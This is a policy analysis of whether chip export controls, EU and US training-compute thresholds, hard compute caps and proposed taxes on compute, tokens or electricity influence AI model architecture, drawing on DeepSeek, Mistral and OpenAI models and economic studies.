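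In June 2026, the Shenzhen government claimed that a team led by Huawei, not DeepSeek, had post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Post-training is the further training that follows the main run. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) adds that Chinese chipmakers have had success with inference but struggle with training, which is much more complex.

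Huawei and DeepSeek have since worked more closely together. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report that on 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend support for several of its core software libraries. They argue that Huawei needs a leading developer to prove its chips, while DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed news of the plan from the Chinese outlet STAR Market Daily, which cited several industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes the same plan, so far only reported, under which Ascend 950 chips would be the main training hardware.

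None of this establishes that Huawei's chips caused any part of V4's architecture. Hiding transfers works on both makes of chip, and a smaller KV cache saves memory on either. Training V5 on Ascend would be a better test. DeepSeek would then have to fit a whole design to chips it uses only because of the controls and China's self-reliance policy.

### Developers without chip controls

Mistral, a French company to which the American export controls don't apply, also chose a mixture of experts for Mistral Large 4. If the controls had pushed DeepSeek towards this design, developers with free access to chips should have used it less. Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, the same number as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. That is nearly 5 per cent of Mistral's model and about 3 per cent of DeepSeek's.

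The older models that Zhao and colleagues use for comparison support the same conclusion. Llama 3.1 405B came from an American company with very large numbers of chips, and Qwen2.5-72B came from a Chinese company under the same controls as DeepSeek, yet both are dense. Controls were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to adopt a mixture of experts. A cause that affects every developer, such as the cost of training and serving large models, fits this pattern better.

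Several of the underlying ideas are also older than the controls. DeepSeek's engineers credit the sharing of keys and values between attention units to a 2019 paper by Noam Shazeer, then at Google. YOCO, a design other researchers published in 2024, inspired the two-part structure of V4.1-Flash.

This comparison has some weaknesses. Mistral has far less money than the largest American companies, so its budget may limit it much as a chip shortage would. It could also have copied improvements that DeepSeek made because of the controls, in which case the comparison would underestimate the controls' effect. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would make the best comparison group, but they don't publish the full architectures of their leading models. A company can also adopt a design for ordinary reasons but develop it earlier or further because chips are scarce. DeepSeek has cut its cache size per token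 437-fold since its first model, and nobody has measured how much of that reduction it would have made with plenty of chips.

### Causal studies of export controls

Economists have better ways to isolate the effect of export controls, but they have applied them to companies and trade, not to AI models. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had proposed controlling 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported products from any of the 59 controlled categories with companies that had imported products only from the other 18, before and after the rule. It accounts for lasting differences between companies and for anything that affected a whole county in a particular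 year.

The rule reduced the affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States by 89.5 per cent of their earlier average, and their imports of these goods from all countries by 55.4 per cent, so other suppliers filled only part of the gap. At the same time, the companies' spending on research and development rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Patents related to the controlled products rose by 65.1 per cent, and other patents by 41.6 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their applications for related patents, but their other applications didn't rise significantly.

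In AI, the suppliers resemble Huawei, which gains customers when American chips are unavailable and so has reason to improve its own. DeepSeek is more like the importers, since it has to manage with fewer or worse chips and can look for savings anywhere. The broad increase in the importers' patents suggests that companies do more than replace the missing product, much like the induced innovation Popp found when energy prices rose.

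However, officials didn't choose the dropped products at random. In their review, they considered military usefulness first, then how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold the same product. If the Chinese government was already supporting research on goods with military uses, the method might attribute the effects of that support to the rule. Liu and colleagues find the response mainly among private companies, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since private companies can also receive subsidies. Patents are also as imperfect a measure here as in the energy studies.

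*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly export data on 32 semiconductor-industry product types, from January 2017 to August 2024, to estimate the effects of four rounds of American restrictions imposed between June 2020 and November 2023. It compares exports before and after the restrictions with exports of products and to destinations that weren't affected. American chip exports to China fell by 21 per cent. Exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by an average of 66.2 per cent, or roughly $11.45 billion a year, with the largest increase from the European Union. This suggests that China bought equipment elsewhere to expand its own production.

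Bonnet and colleagues also calculate that the fall in American chip exports was equivalent to that from an export tax of about 4 to 7 per cent. This seems very low for a policy that many people credit with changing AI design because it is an average over broad categories that include many ordinary chips. The effect was much more severe than a 7 per cent price increase for a company that needed thousands of the most advanced chips and couldn't legally buy them.

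Neither study measures model architecture. The first makes it plausible that companies innovate more when they lose access to an important input, and the second makes it plausible that the controls substantially changed what China could buy. But a company can spend more on research and still build the same kind of model, or redesign a model without filing a patent. So the two studies can't establish whether the controls influenced any of the designs described above.

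### The 63-fold gap in training cost

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million, 63 times the $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3. He finds no statistically significant difference between American and Chinese companies in the cost of a FLOP, so he concludes that the gap came from architectural innovation, specifically V3's mixture of experts, rather than hardware prices.

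His figures show that V3 was cheaper than GPT-4.5 because it used less computation. GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴, a 115-fold difference. Dividing each model's cost by its computation shows that DeepSeek paid about 1.8 times as much per FLOP, so the difference in cost was smaller, at 63-fold.

The mixture of experts can explain only part of the gap in training compute between GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, so a dense model of the same total size would take 18 times as much computation on the same text. The remaining factor of more than six must come from something else, such as a larger model or more training data. The figure of 18 is probably too high, because a dense model could probably match V3 with fewer parameters. The 405-billion-parameter Llama takes about ten times as much computation per token as V3, and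 Zhao and colleagues consider V3 comparable or better. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's architecture. If it is also a mixture of experts, the difference in design would explain even less of the gap.

The two companies also paid for different models. OpenAI may have chosen to spend much more on a larger model, so the difference in spending may not reflect a difference in efficiency. A fair comparison would need two models of equal quality with known architectures.

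The test of hardware prices has problems as well. Its result, p = 0.228, is consistent with equal prices but doesn't establish them. More importantly, export controls work mainly by limiting how many chips a company can get. A company that pays the usual price for 2,000 chips and can't obtain another 10,000 would look unaffected in data on cost per FLOP. Even if architecture accounted for the whole gap, Du's calculation couldn't show why DeepSeek chose it. DeepSeek could have adopted a mixture of experts because it was short of chips, even if that design produced the saving.

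### Did scarcity help or hinder?

Liu and colleagues quote opposing views of the controls. The analyst Dan Wang concludes that American restrictions have on balance "accelerated China's innovation drive", while Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary, argued that the controls were working because Chinese technology was years behind.

DeepSeek's history gives some support to Wang's view. The company had about an eighth of the chips its network could connect, so it had good reason to use each one efficiently, and it reorganised its training around the H800's slow links. But the main argument against crediting scarcity is also strong. Every large developer pays for arithmetic, memory and electricity, and most of DeepSeek's published reasons for its designs refer to those costs. Developers not subject to chip controls have arrived at similar designs, so this kind of efficiency looks like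 normal progress in an expensive industry.

A chip shortage can also slow architectural research, because experiments need the same chips as other work. Zhao and colleagues report that V3's cluster processed about 273 billion tokens a day. Their figure of 250 billion FLOP per token and Du's total for the whole run imply that training V3 once would occupy the cluster for about seven weeks, so DeepSeek could hardly train several full-size versions to compare designs. Zhao and colleagues call thorough testing at full scale prohibitively expensive. They tested each technique extensively on small models, made minor adjustments on large ones, and then combined everything in a single training run. With eight times as many chips, the company could in principle have trained eight designs at the same time.

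Testing at a small scale can miss problems that appear only in large models. During training of DeepSeek's V4, the loss jumped repeatedly. Its engineers found two fixes but admit they don't fully understand why they work. Extra full-size runs might have helped them find out, although developers with far more compute also rely on fixes that nobody has explained. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trails the best closed models by about three to six months.

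V4 only partly fits the expectation that a chip shortage makes developers improve proven designs instead of trying unfamiliar ones. DeepSeek reused V3's module for predicting further tokens without modification because it had already been validated in V3. But it also replaced the attention layers, changed the connections between layers and switched to a different training algorithm for most of the parameters. The shortage evidently didn't prevent large changes, but there is no record of the designs that DeepSeek rejected, or never considered, because it lacked the chips to test them.

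## Do compute thresholds and caps change how models are built?

There is no good evidence yet that any company has redesigned a model to stay below a training-compute threshold. But the rules count compute in ways that favour some designs over others, and it is possible to work out which ones.

### The thresholds in force

The European Union has two thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much compute its training used, and an unusually versatile model can count even if its training used less than 10²³ FLOP. The draft guidelines set the figure at 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison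 of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised it because the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic and other non-commercial groups.

The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and so poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Crossing the threshold changes more for openly released models. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they can be exempt from some documentation duties, but only if they don't pose systemic risk.

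Under a separate rule, companies that modify someone else's model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

The EU has kept its threshold at 10²⁵ despite several attempts to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change the timetable for general-purpose models' duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission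 has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In September, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on ways to govern AI models in use, still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

American thresholds are ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect in January 2027. A federal reporting rule in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also used 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

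### What the EU counts

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before release. This includes compute used for the main training run, for later fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, which is training text that another model writes. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

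A provider doesn't have to count compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, exploratory research or training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It can also leave out compute used for recalculating intermediate results to save memory, so a developer short of memory can do this without moving closer to the threshold.

All operations count equally toward the legal total, whatever their numerical precision. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers can therefore save a developer money without reducing that total. Mixtures of experts reduce both the cost and the total, because only operations actually performed count. Looping a token through the same layers several times doesn't reduce the total, since each pass counts.

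Providers can estimate the total in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by the hours of use, peak speed and average utilisation, or calculate it from the architecture. For large dense transformers, the guidelines accept the formula of six times parameters times tokens. They define "large" as having many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, a test that practically every language model passes. The original condition in Kaplan and colleagues' work concerns the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token, so the Commission appears to have confused width with parameter count. The formula omits the computation needed to compare tokens with earlier ones, so its error is small if most training text is in short pieces but would grow with long-context training.

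### Mixtures of experts near the threshold

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the choice between dense and sparse designs affects the compute count. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The table compares it with V4-Pro, DeepSeek's larger 2026 model, and with hypothetical dense models. All figures cover only the main training run and use the simple formula.

| Model | Parameters used per token (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training FLOP | Multiple of 10²⁵ |
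|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.33 |
| Dense model of V3's total size | 671 | 14.8 | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 |
| Largest dense model at the EU line | 113 | 14.8 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 32 | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.94 |
| Dense model of V4-Pro's total size | 1,600 | 32 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 31 |

Trained on the same text as V3, an equally sparse mixture of experts could have about two trillion parameters before it reached the EU threshold, compared with 113 billion for a dense model. Llama 3.1 405B is a fairer comparison because it is a dense model of similar quality to V3. It would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on V3's text, at 2,448 billion FLOP per token. Two models of roughly equal quality can therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold because of their architecture.

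The calculation that puts V4-Pro just below the EU threshold doesn't show that DeepSeek aimed to stay under it. It leaves out post-training, which the EU counts and which would need to add only about 6 per cent to the main run's compute to reach the threshold. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's earlier R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as the training of its base model, according to an article by Epoch AI and policy researchers at Google DeepMind. A similar share for V4-Pro would bring its total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The EU also allows providers an error margin of 30 per cent, so the true value behind a reported figure of 9.4 × 10²⁴ could be anywhere between 6.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵.

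The V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026) lists the model's architecture, parameters, context length and licence but gives no training FLOP or token count, so the estimate above relies on the token count in the company's technical paper. The omission isn't suspicious in itself, because the EU requires compute information in documentation for authorities but not in what providers give to other companies. Even an exact total below 10²⁵ FLOP wouldn't show that DeepSeek meant to stay under the threshold, because it had other reasons to limit training, including a shortage of chips and the cost of the run. It had also already adopted mixtures of experts for V3.

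### Ways to lower the count

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identify four ways to get a more capable model without a matching increase in counted training compute. The Commission's guidelines, published later, address some of these gaps.

| Method | Estimated effect | Treatment in the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 2% better performance once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute | Counted if the provider does it; another company takes on duties only above one-third |
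| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Teacher's training not counted; private data it generates is |
| Expanding a trained model | 20–76% less training compute | Training of the original parameters counted |
| More inference | About 100 times less training compute for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Use after release not counted |

If one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it, the model can pass the compute threshold without either company having to notify the Commission. Suppose the first company uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second uses 2.6 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.06 × 10²⁵, but the second company doesn't become the provider because it used slightly less than a third of the original compute, and the first company isn't responsible for the second one's work. The Commission could still designate the resulting model. Pistillo and Villalobos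 proposed a much lower limit of 15 per cent for the American rule.

Expansion means adding parameters to a trained model instead of training a new one from scratch. It saves compute, but the European Commission requires providers to include in a model's training compute whatever was used to train any existing weights it builds on.

On paper, distillation reduces a model's compute count by more. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens using 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, generates 10 trillion tokens of private training text for a student with 20 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁴, so the student's count is 5.2 × 10²⁴, about half the threshold. If the company published the text, even the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to generate it would not count.

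The guidelines may partly close this gap in another way, because they define a model broadly and treat whatever a provider develops from its large training run as the same model. They cite distillation as one reason the boundaries between models are unclear. On a strict reading, a student model could inherit its teacher's systemic-risk status when both come from one company. The guidelines don't explain how that fits with leaving the teacher's training out of the count. New York legislators addressed distillation more directly in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

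The last method, using more inference, is the hardest to regulate with a training threshold. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷. According to Ansari, neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one imposes any duty on inference.

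However, replacing training with inference to avoid regulation would usually use much more compute than it saved. Suppose a developer would have trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and used the same amount again to run it over its lifetime. To keep training at 10²⁵ FLOP and get the same performance, it would need about 4.8 times as much inference by Ord's rule. That saves 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training but adds 1.1 × 10²⁶ in inference, nearly six times as much. A developer could limit the extra inference to hard questions, where it helps most, but with current techniques the gains also level off. Companies have adopted long reasoning because it makes models more capable, and lower training compute for legal purposes is at most a side benefit.

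### How much a threshold is worth avoiding

The duties all begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer stays below that threshold only if complying would cost more than the lost performance is worth.

The refitted Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of that drop in performance. For a dense model, cutting a planned run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP raises the reducible loss, the part that training can remove, by about 3 per cent. The increase is 22 per cent for a run planned at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 51 per cent for one planned at 10²⁶. A company planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be unlikely to accept a model that much worse to avoid safety evaluations, but one planning 1.2 × 10²⁵ might accept the smaller drop, particularly if a more efficient design could make up the difference.

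The duties could be expensive compared with the run itself. Du's figures imply that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $16 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per FLOP and $9 million at GPT-4.5's. A hypothetical compliance cost of $2 million would add between 12 and 22 per cent. A company that already has a model above the threshold would pay less to comply for its next one, because it can reuse its evaluation methods and security. Any effect on model design is therefore most likely among smaller companies approaching the threshold for the first time.

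Those companies could also cut training compute without a new architecture. Heavy expected use favours small models trained on a lot of text, but a training threshold favours larger models trained on less. In the earlier worked case, the larger model, designed without regard to inference, took about half as much compute to train as the cheapest design but nearly three times as much to run. A developer near a threshold might therefore choose a larger model even though it needs more compute to run.

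The European Commission's examples show that a small model can exceed the lower compute threshold while a larger one stays below it. Training a language model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the threshold. A model with 3.8 billion parameters stayed below it, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

### Looking for models just below the line

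If developers adjust their models to avoid a threshold, unusually many models should fall just below it and unusually few just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching and use it to study how taxpayers respond when a tax rule changes at a certain income. They estimate how many taxpayers would be near that income if the distribution were smooth, then compare that estimate with the actual number.

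No published study appears to have found AI models bunching just below a compute threshold, and the available data are probably too sparse to reveal it. Epoch keeps the main public database of training compute. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found around 20 models in it above 10²⁵ FLOP and no known model above 10²⁶. If models were as common just below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold as in the tenfold range above it, about three would fall between 7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. Finding five or six could easily be chance.

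The sample should grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10²⁶. That leaves 84 between the two thresholds and, by the same reasoning, about 13 in the window just below 10²⁶. That count would typically vary by about four by chance, so 20 or more would be worth investigating.

But the test also needs accurate figures. Many developers don't publish their training data or architecture, so outside estimates involve guesswork, and a twofold error can move a model from one side of the window to the other. Official notifications wouldn't help much, because providers send them only for models that reach the threshold. Even accurate reports could show bunching without any change in design, since a provider can report the lower end of the permitted error margin. Some companies might also avoid the rule by not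 offering a model in the EU, without changing its architecture.

A change in the threshold would provide better evidence. If developers are limiting compute to stay below it, then after the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, any excess of models just below 10²⁵ should disappear and a new one should form just below 10²⁶. The effect should also be stronger for models sold in the EU than for other models. To connect this effect with architecture, researchers would need to know whether models just below the threshold are sparser, or more often distilled, than those further away. Planning documents in which a company compared designs against the threshold would be even more direct evidence.

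### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Training compute can also fall for reasons unrelated to the law. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, a 2025 Epoch analysis, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor because further training of a smaller model brought larger gains for the money. Scaling up that kind of training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments, and OpenAI was competing to release new models. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again.

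An article by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind shows how large those gains could be. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which was probably based on GPT-4o, scored 77 per cent on a test of difficult science questions, against GPT-4o's 48 per cent. On hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's main run, though o1 also used more compute for inference. The researchers estimate that using the same compute for additional ordinary training would have achieved almost nothing.

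OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after President Trump had revoked the federal rule and before California's governor signed the state law. This timing is evidence against the idea that OpenAI was avoiding a threshold, which the FLOP figures alone might suggest because Du's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 3.8 × 10²⁶, well above the American threshold of 10²⁶. Commercial reasons are enough to explain OpenAI's choice, as they would be in many future cases, so any single model is a poor test of whether thresholds work.

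### The case against thresholds

Critics' first objection is that training compute is the wrong measure. Epoch AI and its collaborators argue that when the EU drafted the AI Act, ordinary training on text made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute and predicted its capabilities reasonably well. Reasoning training now adds far more capability per FLOP than ordinary training does, and distillation, reward models and tools add capability that the count can miss. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that the EU threshold may not capture the real source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators interpret "cumulative" compute very broadly. The Commission's guidelines later took a broad view and included reinforcement learning that updates the model, but they give its FLOPs no more weight than any others.

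Supporters usually reply that a threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look. Developers allocate compute before training begins, and regulators can audit it afterwards and compare it between companies. The most capable models will probably continue to come from the largest compute budgets. Ansari similarly argues that thresholds are useful for an initial selection, but that regulators also need ways to monitor models in use. The EU can also designate models below the threshold, which helps it cover capable models trained with less compute, provided the Commission finds out about them.

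A fixed threshold becomes outdated, even as a filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months. It also reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. At that growth rate, about 20 months after a tenfold increase, leading models would be as far above the new threshold as they had been above the old one. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, but it has no formula for doing so. Raising the threshold would free many mid-sized developers from any pressure to redesign and shift that pressure to a few larger ones.

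In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a think-tank paper with Amazon and Microsoft among its supporters, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) object that FLOP thresholds favour some technical designs over others, which they think regulation shouldn't do. V3 supports their point, since it falls below the threshold and a dense model of similar quality would exceed it. But a threshold based on total parameters would favour dense models instead, because it would count V4-Pro as nearly four times the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Tests of what a model can do would be more neutral, but a developer can run them properly only once it has a model to test.

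Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that thresholds encourage providers to optimise their models to fall below the line without making them less dangerous. This is plausible for companies near the threshold. The loss of performance would strongly deter companies well above it, and those well below it have nothing to avoid. False reporting, which requires no redesign, may be the larger problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify that developers report their training compute accurately.

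### Hard caps

Developers can't exceed a compute cap by paying for evaluations, as they can with a threshold, so a design that reaches the same quality with half the compute helps them as much as doubling the cap would. A cap therefore gives developers a stronger incentive to choose efficient architectures than a threshold does, and the incentive lasts as long as they want better models.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that argues for an international mechanism to pause AI development, admits that better architectures and training methods would soon make any fixed compute limit outdated. Regulators could respond by repeatedly lowering the limit or by restricting the research that makes it less effective.

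In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced AI, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and track AI chips to enforce the limit. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times that much compute. Under the limit, a developer could train a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters on only 4.5 trillion tokens, less than a third of what DeepSeek used. The agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

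The proposal's training limit makes efficient designs much more valuable, while its research ban stops people from looking for many of them. If governments enforced both, developers would probably rely on efficient methods that are already public, such as mixtures of experts and distillation, and architectures would change slowly. If they enforced only the limit, developers would probably search harder for new designs.

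How far that search could get depends on how much compute it needs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Half of them could still have been developed with only the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. Both limits are far stricter than a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This explains why MIRI, where he works, proposes to restrict research as well.

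A count of innovations doesn't show how much each one helps, though, and some help far more at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) measured how much more compute an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, needs to reach the same loss as a transformer. The transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold at the smallest scale they considered to over 800-fold at the largest, a figure they extrapolated from smaller experiments. The benefits of many other innovations changed little with scale. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 that they could explain.

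A cap would therefore have reduced the benefit of the transformer much more than its chance of being invented. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the design at Google, reports training its larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. If the advantage grows as a power of compute, a developer stopped halfway between Gundlach and colleagues' two extremes, measured in orders of magnitude, would gain about 70-fold instead of 800-fold, which is still ample reason to switch. A design that outperforms its rivals only above the permitted amount of compute would fare much worse, because developers would see only the range in which it loses.

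## What would a tax on compute, tokens or electricity change?

No government appears to have taxed FLOP or AI tokens yet, so nobody has observed how developers respond to such a tax. Virginia has taxed data centres' electricity since July 2026, but the tax probably adds less than one per cent to the cost of running a chip. The effects on model design in this section are therefore predictions, based on how each tax would change the relative costs of different designs.

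### The proposals of 2026

Most supporters of these taxes want to raise revenue or protect jobs. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, and that this revenue would shrink if AI replaced many workers. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

Andrew Yang, a former Democratic presidential candidate, has campaigned for a compute tax because he expects AI to eliminate office jobs first and jobs such as truck driving later. Supporters haven't agreed on what to tax. UDN's *課徵算力稅 美國主流議題*, a Taiwanese article on the American debate, describes two main options, which are to tax data-centre operators or to tax the tokens that companies and individuals use.

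The investor Mark Cuban proposed in May that commercial AI providers pay a levy of less than 50 cents per million tokens. According to Digital Today, a South Korean technology outlet, he argued that the tax would push companies to improve their tokenisation, caching, routing and regional use of computing, and so reduce the burden on the power grid. He expected it to raise about $10 billion a year at first. At less than 50 cents per million, that would require more than 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year.

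In August, Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced a bill to tax major AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs. A company would pay 2 per cent of the value of its tokens or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services, whichever is more, and these rates would rise with unemployment above 5 per cent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Days later, Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a tax on the electricity used by data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. At her rate of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, that implies 176 billion taxed kilowatt-hours a year.

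| Proposal | What it would tax | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | Computing power, exact base unsettled | Public proposal |
| Cuban | Tokens from commercial providers, under 50 cents per million | Public proposal |
| Casar, Jacobs and Foushee | Token value at 2% or AI revenue at 3%, whichever yields more | House bill, not passed |
| Salinas | Data-centre electricity, 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | House bill, not passed |
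| Wyden | Gross receipts of data-centre operators | Draft proposal |
| Warren | AI companies, partly by their data centres' energy use | Public proposal |
| Virginia | Data-centre electricity, 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | In force until July 2028 |

All four proposals from members of Congress come from Democrats, who won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' Senate majority at 56 to 44. That is short of the 60 votes it usually takes to end a filibuster, but *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that Congress can pass major tax bills by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. President Trump could still veto a bill passed this way. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any AI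 laws as uncertain because each party controls part of the government. The House bills lapse when the outgoing Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### A tax on FLOP

Most versions of a compute tax would use a proxy such as electricity or chip-hours, but a tax on each FLOP is the simplest to analyse. The table compares four hypothetical ways of answering the same question, assuming the answers are equally good. The small models have 10 billion parameters and the large dense model has 100 billion. The mixture of experts also has 100 billion but uses 10 billion for each token. The looped model passes each token through its layers ten times.

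| Design | Memory for parameters | Tokens written | FLOP | Tax per FLOP (first row = 100) | Flat tax per token (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model, long written reasoning | 20 GB | 5,000 | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 100 |
| Large dense model, short written reasoning | 200 GB | 500 | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 10 |
| Mixture of experts, short written reasoning | 200 GB | 500 | 10¹³ | 10 | 10 |
| Small looped model, latent reasoning | 20 GB | 500 | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 10 |

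A FLOP tax would favour the mixture of experts, which would be taxed a tenth as much as the large dense model that takes up the same memory. The tax would also make it more expensive to save memory by doing extra arithmetic. DeepSeek's compressed attention saves memory this way, so the tax would weaken the case for it.

Some common ways to save money would not reduce a tax on operations. Unless the law gave low-precision operations less weight, a developer would pay the same tax on an 8-bit operation as on a 16-bit one. A provider using speculative decoding would also pay tax on the operations used to check draft tokens that the large model then rejects.

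The effect would depend largely on what is taxed. A tax only on training compute would give developers a reason to train larger models on less text and spend more on running them, much as they would near a training threshold. A flat charge per chip-hour would encourage companies to buy the fastest chips and keep them busy, because a chip that is twice as fast would incur half as much tax per FLOP.

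### A tax on tokens

Under a flat token tax, a developer would owe the same amount for each of the last three designs in the table, although one of them uses a tenth of the FLOP of the others. The tax gives developers a reason to generate fewer tokens, but not to use less computation per token. A developer could use a larger model that needs less written reasoning, or have the model reason in its internal states (latent reasoning), which produces no text to tax.

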